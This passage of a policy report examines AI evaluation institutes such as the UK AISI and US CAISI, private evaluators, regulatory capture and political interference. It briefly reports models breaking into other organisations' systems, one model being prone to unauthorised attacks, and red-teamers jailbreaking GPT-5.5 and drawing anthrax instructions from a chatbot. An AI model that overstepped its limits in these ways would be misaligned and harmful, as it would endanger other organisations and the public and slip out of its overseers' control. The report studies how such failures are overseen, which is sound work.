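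One of these findings is already out of date. Both models stopped benefiting from extra tokens before they had used 1 million, but AISI found in 2026 that newer models kept improving up to 50 million. Shared settings therefore need an expiry date, because if the network had made its 2025 finding a permanent rule, all its members would now be underestimating new models.

As well as working together on methods, UK AISI and CAISI ran a quick joint test of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Kimi K3 scored 32% on writing working attacks on software, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But it never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any program on the target. The leading models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

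Working with an ally may also help a finding reach the public, because a government would probably find it harder to shelve a report that an ally had also signed and wanted to publish. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested an earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do. This is one person's account, but it suggests approval can take much longer than testing.

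Britain and Germany made a more limited agreement in June 2026. In their *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, published by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, they agree to share best practice on evaluation, align their research priorities and exchange expertise. Neither promises the other access to unreleased models or full test results. Germany also made clear that the cooperation respects the powers of the EU's AI Office.

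### What a smaller partner gains and still cannot check

Britain has more to offer than most of its partners. After AISI's tests of Mythos in April 2026, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). The next month, Australia signed a memorandum with Britain under which the two countries aim to share information about new AI capabilities and risks, exchange testing methods and do joint research (Australian Government, 2026). Working with an established institute can save a new one years, because it can start with working software and proven methods.

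If a partner reports that an unreleased model is safe enough, a smaller country usually can't rerun the test, read the transcripts or find out whether the partner left out a classified result. It also can't tell whether the conclusion holds for its own languages and networks.

Even a large country starts out dependent on foreign institutes. Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an institute, which began as a small virtual unit drawing on the federal cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) warn in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that until Germany builds its own capacity, it will depend heavily on what foreign institutes are willing to share. They also see a problem in both parent agencies having enforcement powers, because developers may fear that information they volunteer to the institute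 will end up in a regulatory case. Foreign institutes that have promised developers confidentiality could have the same worry. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute give the two regulators only general findings that don't identify a developer.

A small country can reduce its dependence without much money. It can check whether a partner's methods are sound by rerunning the partner's test on an open-weight model and comparing scores, though this won't show whether the partner passes on everything it finds. It can ask for a notice period before any withdrawal and for the right to keep its copies of shared tests. It will also get better terms if it has something the others need. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them for the joint exercise, and its participation gave the other institutes a Kiswahili test they could not easily have made themselves.

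### When a private evaluator will do

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked at how nine other risky industries divide inspections between the state and private firms. They first ask how critical a test is, which depends on whether the risk could harm outsiders, how well it is understood, how expensive a company's claims are to verify, and whether the tester needs sensitive information. For a critical test, they say the state should do the work or appoint someone independent. For a less critical one, they ask who has the staff, skill and access to do it most efficiently, and a large volume of routine work favours private firms. They then choose the kind of evaluator that fits both answers.

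They also split each test into three tasks: designing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In American aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private firms collect and judge the evidence, and the state checks the firms.

By this reasoning, the state should run AI tests that involve national security or need more than ordinary access to a model, such as attacks on an unfiltered version. Stein and colleagues would leave standard benchmarks, governance audits and most security audits to private firms under public supervision, but not security audits that reveal information an attacker could use.

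One estimate is that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU may need hundreds of people, including up to a dozen to gather evidence on a single threat. The total comes from scaling the number of public staff in each American case to an AI industry worth $25bn.

| American regime | Actual public staff | Scaled to a $25bn industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
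| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Securities | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Accounting | Under 30 | Under 30 |

Stein and colleagues rightly call these figures rough first estimates. The nuclear figure comes from multiplying 40 people by more than 30. Scaling by revenue also means that if the AI industry's sales doubled, it would need twice as many inspectors, even if the same few companies released the same number of models. The study describes how these industries work but does not assess how well their inspections prevent harm.

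The per-threat estimate is more useful for planning. A dozen people for each of AISI's six risk areas comes to 72, which AISI could supply from its 100 or so technical staff if most of them worked on testing. CAISI probably could not supply that many, since it has at most about 65 people.

### The turn to independent verification organisations

American legislators have begun to look for that capacity in privately run independent verification organisations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists the relevant laws and bills as of October 2026, and the table shows the main ones.

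| Law or proposal | Status | What it requires | Who approves the evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | A voluntary pilot | Department of Consumer Protection, which can choose up to five |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | Nobody named; auditors must be competent and financially independent |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No developer has to have an evaluation | Government Operations Agency |
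| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Audits of frontier models twice a year | CAISI |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Assessments of very large frontier developers twice a year | Commerce Department |

Only Illinois has made outside audits compulsory, and they don't begin until 2028. California's law gives qualified evaluators official status but doesn't guarantee them customers. A separate California law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut gives developers an incentive to be evaluated by letting those that pass use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. The federal discussion draft, from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would override some state AI laws and protect evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct.

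Even compulsory yearly audits are infrequent compared with how fast models improve. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow almost sixfold between yearly audits and about 2.4 times between half-yearly ones. Audits on a fixed schedule may work well for a developer's security and internal rules, which change more slowly, but they cannot replace tests of each important new model.

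Kalkar and colleagues object that these schemes concentrate on frontier developers and catastrophic risks. They want evaluators also to examine how hospitals, employers and public agencies use AI, and they would limit each finding to the version and use that the evaluator tested. Some of the group work for evaluation organisations, which would gain from a larger market. The limit is still sensible, because a model that drafts emails safely may be unfair when it screens job applicants.

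AI developers have acted sooner than lawmakers. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies and give them employee-like privileges and access to models before release. Anthropic then set up an evaluation practice with the consulting firm Accenture. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over what the evaluators may publish have already begun. Because the commitments are voluntary, the companies can change the terms or choose different evaluators.

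### What METR saw inside Anthropic

The best public example of such access began a few weeks before those promises. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. That is about 27 evaluator-weeks of work, which a state institute could staff.

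METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Its main measurement, from Anthropic's version of a public capability index, gave 1.9 times. Including other developers' models lowered that to 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

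No outsider could have worked this out from Anthropic's public statements. In its August risk report, the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There it gave a central estimate just under 2 and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR used the private figures to calculate a value of 1.97 for one indicator. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

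Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern for safety as well as for business. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to describe in general terms what was removed, so readers at least know how much is missing.

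But METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. An outside expert might have interpreted it differently but now has no chance to. People are drawing large conclusions from the headline figure. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a "naive extrapolation" could put fully self-improving AI less than a year away.

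A state institute could fill part of this gap. Its cleared staff could read the full evidence, which a rival developer must not see, and say publicly whether they agree with METR's conclusion. METR already works with AISI and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office, so the contacts exist. Anthropic would have to agree to share the evidence, or a law would have to require it.

### Public, private or mixed

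A mainly state-run system suits the most dangerous tests. A state institute can use intelligence that companies aren't allowed to see, compare rival developers without working for any of them, and take urgent findings directly to the agencies that must act on them. But it needs a large staff, and if only the state tests models, the public may learn nothing when the government withholds the results. The government apparently withheld its results on DeepSeek-R1 for months, and the administration has reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on advanced models.

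Private evaluators can hire faster and publish without a minister's approval. They can also criticise a developer and keep their access. METR (2026) wrote in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company had relied on a weak staff survey. Anthropic gave METR access again three months later. METR has also compared developers. For its first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read the models' reasoning, and none had editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. But all four companies could have refused. A private evaluator without legal backing sees only what a developer chooses to show, and the developer that most needs inspection may refuse access entirely. It is also difficult to decide who should pay these evaluators.

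In a mixed system, private firms do the routine work and the state concentrates on the critical tests. This makes the best use of scarce public staff, and two independent groups are less likely to miss the same problem. But each side can also assume that the other has checked, and supervising the private firms takes work. Kalkar and colleagues propose a design that needs one body to designate evaluators, another to settle disputes over access, and a panel to review contested findings. If Congress gave the American institute the job of licensing evaluators without more money, its few testers could end up reading applications, and after a few years they might lose the ability to judge the quality of an evaluation.

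A mixed system still looks best, as long as the public institute keeps testing models itself. Stein and colleagues also advise institutes to build their expertise by doing evaluations, not only reviewing them. The institute should run the critical tests, read the evidence that private evaluators cannot publish, and repeat a random sample of their tests each year on the same model versions. If it can't reproduce a result, it should find out why before relying on that evaluator again.

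## How an institute can lose its independence

A state institute has an advantage over a private evaluator only if it can report results that developers and ministers dislike. Both have reasons to interfere, because a finding can delay a developer's launch or drive away its customers, and it can embarrass a minister or upset a company whose investment the government wants. As of late 2026, there is much more public evidence of interference by a government than by developers.

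### What counts as capture

The classic account of how this happens is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argues that industries generally acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. A few firms have a lot at stake in each rule, so they organise and lobby, while millions of consumers each have little at stake and hardly notice. Evaluation institutes make few rules, but they face a similar imbalance because one sentence in a report may be worth millions to a developer, while very few voters will read it.

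Stigler's theory makes capture easy to allege, because almost any decision that a company likes will fit it. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone alleging capture should explain what the public interest required, and show that the agency moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry deliberately brought this about. They also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the agency, from weak capture, in which industry influence makes the agency worse but still worth having, so a weakly captured institute should be repaired rather than closed.

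James Kwak's chapter in the same book describes cultural capture. Officials can adopt the industry's view of the world without any bribe or threat, because they identify with its people, look up to them and know them socially. Kwak's main example was American financial regulation before the 2008 crisis. Conditions in AI testing are similar, since the subject is hard and most of the experts know each other.

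Capture can look much like ordinary cooperation from outside. A practical test is whether the developer's objection changed the finding, its timing or its publication, and, if so, why. If an institute drops a claim because the developer shows that one of the model's tools was disconnected during the test, that is a correction, since the institute would have accepted the same evidence from anyone. The institute has been captured if it drops the claim because the developer is annoyed and the next model is due in a month.

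The test can miss self-censorship, because staff who expect an objection may soften a report before the developer sees it. Comparing the published report with the evaluators' first draft would help reveal this.

### Access, jobs and money

An institute that needs permission to test a developer's next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently. Kalkar and colleagues argue that frontier companies largely decide what evaluators assess, who pays and what the public learns. Access to models also helps institutes recruit. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, a web page about its research fund, advertises "priority access to top models" to job applicants.

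There is no public evidence that AISI has softened a finding to keep its access, and its dealings with OpenAI suggest that it hasn't. In spring 2026 it developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and in September it reported that GPT-6 Astra was more prone to unauthorised attacks than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI still gave AISI early access to GPT-6.2 Astra in November. These two findings were about weak protections and bad behaviour, which make a model look bad. Developers may not mind a report that their model is very good at hacking, since it also advertises the model's skill. Outsiders still can't know whether AISI left anything out.

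Staff could favour a former employer or a future one. AISI has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Because many of its senior appointments last only two years, the companies it tests are obvious next employers. In another field, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them.

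The best argument for hiring from AI developers is that people who have built frontier models know where to look for their weaknesses. An institute that refused to hire them would be easier to fool. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that many AISI staff had given up multimillion-dollar pay packages to join, and that others came from universities and intelligence agencies. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining. The jobs staff take after leaving therefore seem a bigger worry than their previous ones.

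Company money reaches AISI through the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI systems behave as intended. Its 16 backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), as well as investors, philanthropic funds and public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia. The project began in July 2025 with £15m, plus computing power from AWS and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. DIGIT reported that up to £5m in cloud computing credits was available.

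OpenAI's £5.6m helped raise the fund to over £27m in February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI therefore provided about a fifth of the total. The announcement gives no separate amounts for Microsoft or Anthropic. It lists seven members of the project's advisory board, including Sydney Levine, a Google DeepMind scientist, and Zico Kolter, who also sits on OpenAI's board.

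Researchers who hope for another grant may avoid work that would embarrass a funder, and AISI may hesitate to upset a company that supports its flagship research programme. But the money goes to outside researchers in eight countries, and AISI does not need it to test models. Company money would threaten its independence much more if it paid for the tests. The influence may also be short-lived. The government planned a second round for summer 2026, but AISI now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year.

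### Publication and shared assumptions

AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The New York Times. Some secrecy is necessary, but it can protect a developer's reputation as well as the public. For example, AISI staff got a chatbot to give detailed instructions for making anthrax in front of a Times reporter. The newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot, for safety reasons. Withholding the name kept attackers from learning which system to try, but it also meant that customers couldn't find out which one had failed.

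An institute's silence doesn't show outsiders whether it has lost its independence, because an independent institute might keep quiet too. The terms of its access agreement with the developer are more informative. METR disclosed what Anthropic could remove from its reviews, so readers can judge how much influence the company had. Without such a disclosure, readers don't know whether a developer could have blocked a report or only corrected its facts.

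An institute can lose its independence by sharing developers' assumptions. This is harder to detect than a veto because no developer has to object to the institute's work. According to The New York Times, AISI originated in a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them saying that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected, with profound effects on jobs and national security. So the companies were helping to define the problem before the institute existed.

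Critics say the resulting view of risk is too narrow. Araujo and colleagues record complaints that the first institutes might neglect fairness and bias, and that their productive closeness to industry might affect their impartiality. Kalkar and colleagues warn of "industry and ideological capture" if evaluators get used to working on the companies' terms. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official complained that until 2026, AISI's extensive published work covered only American systems. This may be more because AISI's access agreements were with American companies than because it believed Chinese models were harmless.

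Institutes could find it harder to stay independent as models improve. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that oversight requires the ability to judge a system independently, which becomes harder as the system becomes more capable than its overseers. An institute that can't follow how a model solved a task will probably rely more on the developer's explanation. Rost presents the paper's wider patterns as hypotheses, based on one analyst's ratings of six cases.

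An institute and a developer may also agree because they are both right. The breakouts of summer 2026, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' systems, justified their shared concern about hacking. AISI also studies questions that are awkward for the companies, such as whether chatbots can change people's political opinions. To check for gaps in its testing, an institute could ask hospital managers, trade unions and police forces what they would test, and see how much is missing from its own programme.

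### When the government courts the companies

Britain's technology department signed memoranda with three developers in 2025 while AISI, which is part of that department, was testing their models. The clearest example of mixed aims is the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), which covers AI tools for public services, help for start-ups, the supply chain for advanced AI and Anthropic's research partnership with AISI. A minister who wants the commercial parts to succeed has a reason to dislike a harsh AISI report on Anthropic's models.

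Britain announced its deal with Anthropic in February 2025, along with AISI's change of name from "Safety" to "Security". The timing looked bad, but it doesn't show that Anthropic wanted the new name or gained anything from it. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported the two together but described them as separate moves. According to Computer Weekly, the government's new Sovereign AI unit made the agreement, not AISI.

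The UK government's July agreement, *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), aims to "accelerate AI-driven economic growth". Its December agreement, *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), combines the government's growth plan for AI with preparations for much more powerful systems. On the same day, Google DeepMind announced a separate memorandum with AISI on safety and security research. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) calls it an important part of the company's broader collaboration with the British government.

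Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggested that such deals could affect policy because officials who come to depend on OpenAI's tools may be more inclined to favour the company. Investment gives ministers another motive to favour these companies. In a press release about the Google DeepMind deal, the UK government (2025) said a technology pact with the United States had helped secure more than £24.25bn of private investment in a single month. That is over 360 times AISI's annual budget of £66m, although it covers the whole British technology sector, not just these three companies.

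Britain's memoranda with AI developers are not binding. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind texts are expressly voluntary and leave future procurement decisions open, and Google DeepMind's contains no financial commitments, according to the press release. Engadget points out that Britain could still accept a rival's offer after signing with OpenAI. But a company can withdraw just as easily, and Anthropic's research partnership with AISI is as voluntary as the commercial plans in the same memorandum.

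The conflict could soon get worse. The new government plans to replace AISI's parent department with one that is also responsible for business and trade, so the same ministers might have to attract AI companies and receive unfavorable findings about them. The United States already has this arrangement, with CAISI inside the Commerce Department. According to Transformer, some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI elsewhere, partly because the department's main job is to promote economic growth.

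### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) approval of the Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented case of a public body that relied too heavily on the company it oversaw. The FAA must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it, but the law lets it delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, who act for the FAA while the company pays them. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The majority staff of the House transport committee investigated the approval process in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

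In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing had seen signs of the danger in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the simulator result, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone told the agency.

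In 2016 Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, letting it move part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. It also asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the change. Boeing wanted to keep pilot training short. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1m per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. In a survey that year, 39% of the FAA representatives at Boeing who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

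The FAA approved the manual without knowing the facts, which is different from capture. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5bn to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the agency. But the House investigators also described cases, including one about the protection of the MAX's rudder cables, in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. Those cases are much closer to capture, because the specialists had reached a finding and the company's objection apparently changed the outcome.

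The closest comparison in AI is with the independent evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed in their companies. They would work beside the people they are checking and depend on them for information. AISI's evaluators are public employees, so they are better protected from that kind of pressure. But AISI is also sometimes unable to check late changes, such as the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. An institute that tests an early version needs to know what the developer changed afterwards, just as the FAA needed to know that MCAS had become more powerful.

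The FAA could also have insisted on more information or delayed approval, because Boeing could not sell the MAX without the agency's certificate. The institutes lack this power. AISI cannot stop a launch, so a developer usually has less reason to pressure it, but AISI also has less leverage if the developer withholds something. When a government makes a test part of its decision on release, as it did with CAISI's check of the filter on Fable 5, the tester faces pressures more like the FAA's but still lacks the FAA's legal authority.

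Delegation alone does not prove capture. The FAA delegated checks to manufacturers for decades while American air travel became much safer. But plane crashes prompt public investigations that can expose a bad approval. If someone uses a model to plan a cyberattack, investigators may never learn which model it was, let alone which evaluation missed the problem.

### Evidence that AISI has kept its independence

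The New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. AISI had also just broken the protections on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so its findings cover all three companies that signed memoranda with Britain. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks these protections, said developers try to fix the problems and report back. An institute captured by developers would be unlikely to keep producing such findings or to name the model when publishing some of them.

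AISI's report on the July incident named the models involved, mainly Anthropic's Mythos 5, and acknowledged AISI's own errors. An institute that wanted to please Anthropic could have blamed the incident entirely on its own instructions.

This evidence is good but incomplete. If every model fails, no developer looks worse than its rivals, so the finding does little harm to any of them. AISI's trends report also avoids comparing named developers. A harder test of AISI's independence would be a report that one company's protections are much weaker than its competitors', published in the week that company launches a product.

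By Carpenter and Moss's standard, nobody has shown that developers have captured AISI. AISI depends on developers for access and recruits from them, and the government has wanted their investment. All three give developers opportunities for influence, but the public record doesn't show a developer using one to change an AISI finding.

### Pressure from the institute's own government

Governments can also compromise an institute's independence by suppressing findings, including ones that developers would be happy to see published. The same test works for political interference if "the minister" replaces "the developer". The United States had several apparent cases of such interference in 2026.

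In April, Collin Burns lost the job of CAISI director after four days. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department instead said it had chosen another candidate, Chris Fall, while Burns was still going through the hiring process (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

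The White House could not have defended the removal very convincingly as a precaution against industry influence. Burns's career was publicly known, and he had worked for OpenAI too. Officials could have dealt with any conflict of interest before appointing him or kept him away from Anthropic's models. The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which it had designated a supply chain risk earlier that year after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

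Fall resigned in July. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, later wrote that public reporting showed the White House had forced out both directors. MeriTalk, citing Axios, reported that Fall was resigning but did not mention a dismissal.

In a smaller incident, the Commerce Department announced CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, but by 11 May the announcement had disappeared from its website. Rozen (2026) reported the deletion in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The link first led to an error page and then to CAISI's own site. The department and the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions. The deletion removed an official public account of who had agreed to what, but it doesn't seem to have ended CAISI's work, since CAISI was still testing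 models in July, according to Transformer.

The most serious report came on 9 June, when the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, said officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the president's executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story. The Journal linked the pause to fears that advanced models could help with cyber attacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing privately. Developers don't appear to have prompted the pause, since OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before.

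Budd, a Republican senator from the president's own party, also criticized the pause, arguing that published findings help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Budd also pointed out that the executive order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the government's classified assessments with developers and researchers. So even if the pause ended, a security agency would still control when some of the most important results are shared.

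### What the halt stopped

CAISI published three more model assessments between July and September, so the pause may have been short, it may never have covered Chinese models, or officials may have allowed exceptions. The table lists all of CAISI's public reports on particular models.

| Models | Published | Developer's country | Tests for censorship or propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 (two joint reports with AISI) | Late 2024 | United States | No |
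| DeepSeek models | September 2025 | China | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | China | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | China | None reported |
| *Reported halt* | *June 2026* | | |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | China | None reported |
| Kimi K3 (joint with AISI) | July 2026 | China | None reported |
| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | China | None reported |

The halt most likely covered advanced American models, as the later press description of an order about "advanced models" suggests. The table can't confirm this, because CAISI had published no separate report on an American model since 2024. Only CAISI's internal records could show whether the June instruction blocked reports that were about to come out or made official an existing practice of not publishing them.

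Even if CAISI can't publish everything it finds, it still publishes some work on American models and testing methods. It compared GLM-5.2 with the American models GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. NIST also lists two guides issued under the centre's new name, one on preparing for incidents and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do a task. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

CAISI also appears to have stopped publishing results on censorship in Chinese models. The administration's own AI Action Plan told CAISI to study whether these models repeat Communist Party positions, and to publish the results "as appropriate". In August, Khanna complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing such findings and asked the commerce secretary whether it would test future models for propaganda. The CAISI report on GLM-5.2 lists only capabilities, security and safeguards in its scope.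 The published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't cover censorship either, and they came out before the halt, so the change seems to have begun earlier. Nobody has publicly explained why.

Selective publication can mislead people even when every report is accurate. In the joint test that exposed Kimi K3's weak safeguards, UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. That was a sensible way to compare abilities, but readers saw a poor result for the Chinese model's safeguards and no result for the American ones. If CAISI publishes only on Chinese models, such gaps will add up to a flattering picture of American developers, even if no developer asked for it.

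A government can also ignore its institute without interfering in its work. According to Transformer, CAISI was only peripherally involved when the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June. It seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, but its results apparently had little effect on the decision, which White House officials, cabinet members and business leaders were competing to influence. Being ignored is different from being captured, because the institute's work may still be independent, but the public gets little benefit from findings that nobody uses.

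Britain has had no comparable public dispute, and Transformer judged that AISI had more influence across its government. Part of that influence comes from close personal ties, since AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. Those ties help bad news reach the prime minister quickly, but they could also make it easier for Downing Street to ask the institute to keep the news private.

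## Safeguards that protect independence

The founders of an institute should write and publish its protective rules before it tests anything. A developer or minister who wants a finding changed would then have to break a published rule, which is harder than asking for a favour. Most of the evidence for such rules comes from other fields, and the strongest comes from an experiment on pollution auditors in India.

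### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

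The old system already had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. So many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

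The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The 233 plants in the new system, chosen at random, faced four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not pick another.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
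- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants still under the old system so the researchers could compare the two systems.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
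| Back-check readings of the same pollutant that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new system. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from better auditors.

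Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the fall at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The average is partly due to a few extreme readings under the old system, and capping those reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

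The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, because only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was just over the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They could not separate the effects of the four changes, but reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay itself mattered. The experiment was also short, and the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors over a longer period. Gujarat was convinced enough to extend random assignment to the whole state in 2015, using software so that officials could not choose the auditor either.

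### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's trial of randomly assigned auditors had 42 audit firms in its first year and hundreds of plants. A country may have only one AI evaluation institute and half a dozen frontier developers, so random assignment is useful mainly where private evaluators do the testing. A government that licenses four evaluators could randomly assign one to each developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as AI evaluators do. But with so few developers, every evaluator will expect to be assigned to each developer again soon, so random assignment won't remove the temptation to please them.

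Concentration might help in one way, because a well-known evaluator has more reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues think this improves incentives, but say recent American experience shows it isn't enough without oversight.

The practice of paying evaluators from a central pool can be applied to AI evaluation almost unchanged. Developers can pay into the pool as long as they have no say in which evaluator gets the money.

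Back-checks, in which a second team repeats the measurement, carry over best from emissions auditing to AI evaluation, though they take some extra work. Anyone with the right instrument can measure a chimney's true emissions, but a model's score depends on the instructions, tools and token limit. The second team therefore needs the same version of the model and a full record of the settings. The developer has to keep that version available for some weeks, even if a newer one has already replaced it in the product.

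Tying evaluators' pay to accuracy is a bad fit, because an evaluator who earns more for matching a second team's findings has a reason to leave out odd behaviour that the other team might miss.

The effect on pollution may not carry over either. Plants cleaned up because the regulator could punish them, a power most evaluation institutes lack. Honest reports will change what developers do only if customers, ministers or regulators act on them.

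### A basis in statute

When a statute establishes an institute, a minister cannot abolish it or change its purpose by announcement. The American institute has no such protection, and in 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce changed its name and mission through a statement from the secretary. AISI also has no statute of its own, and its parent department is about to cease to exist.

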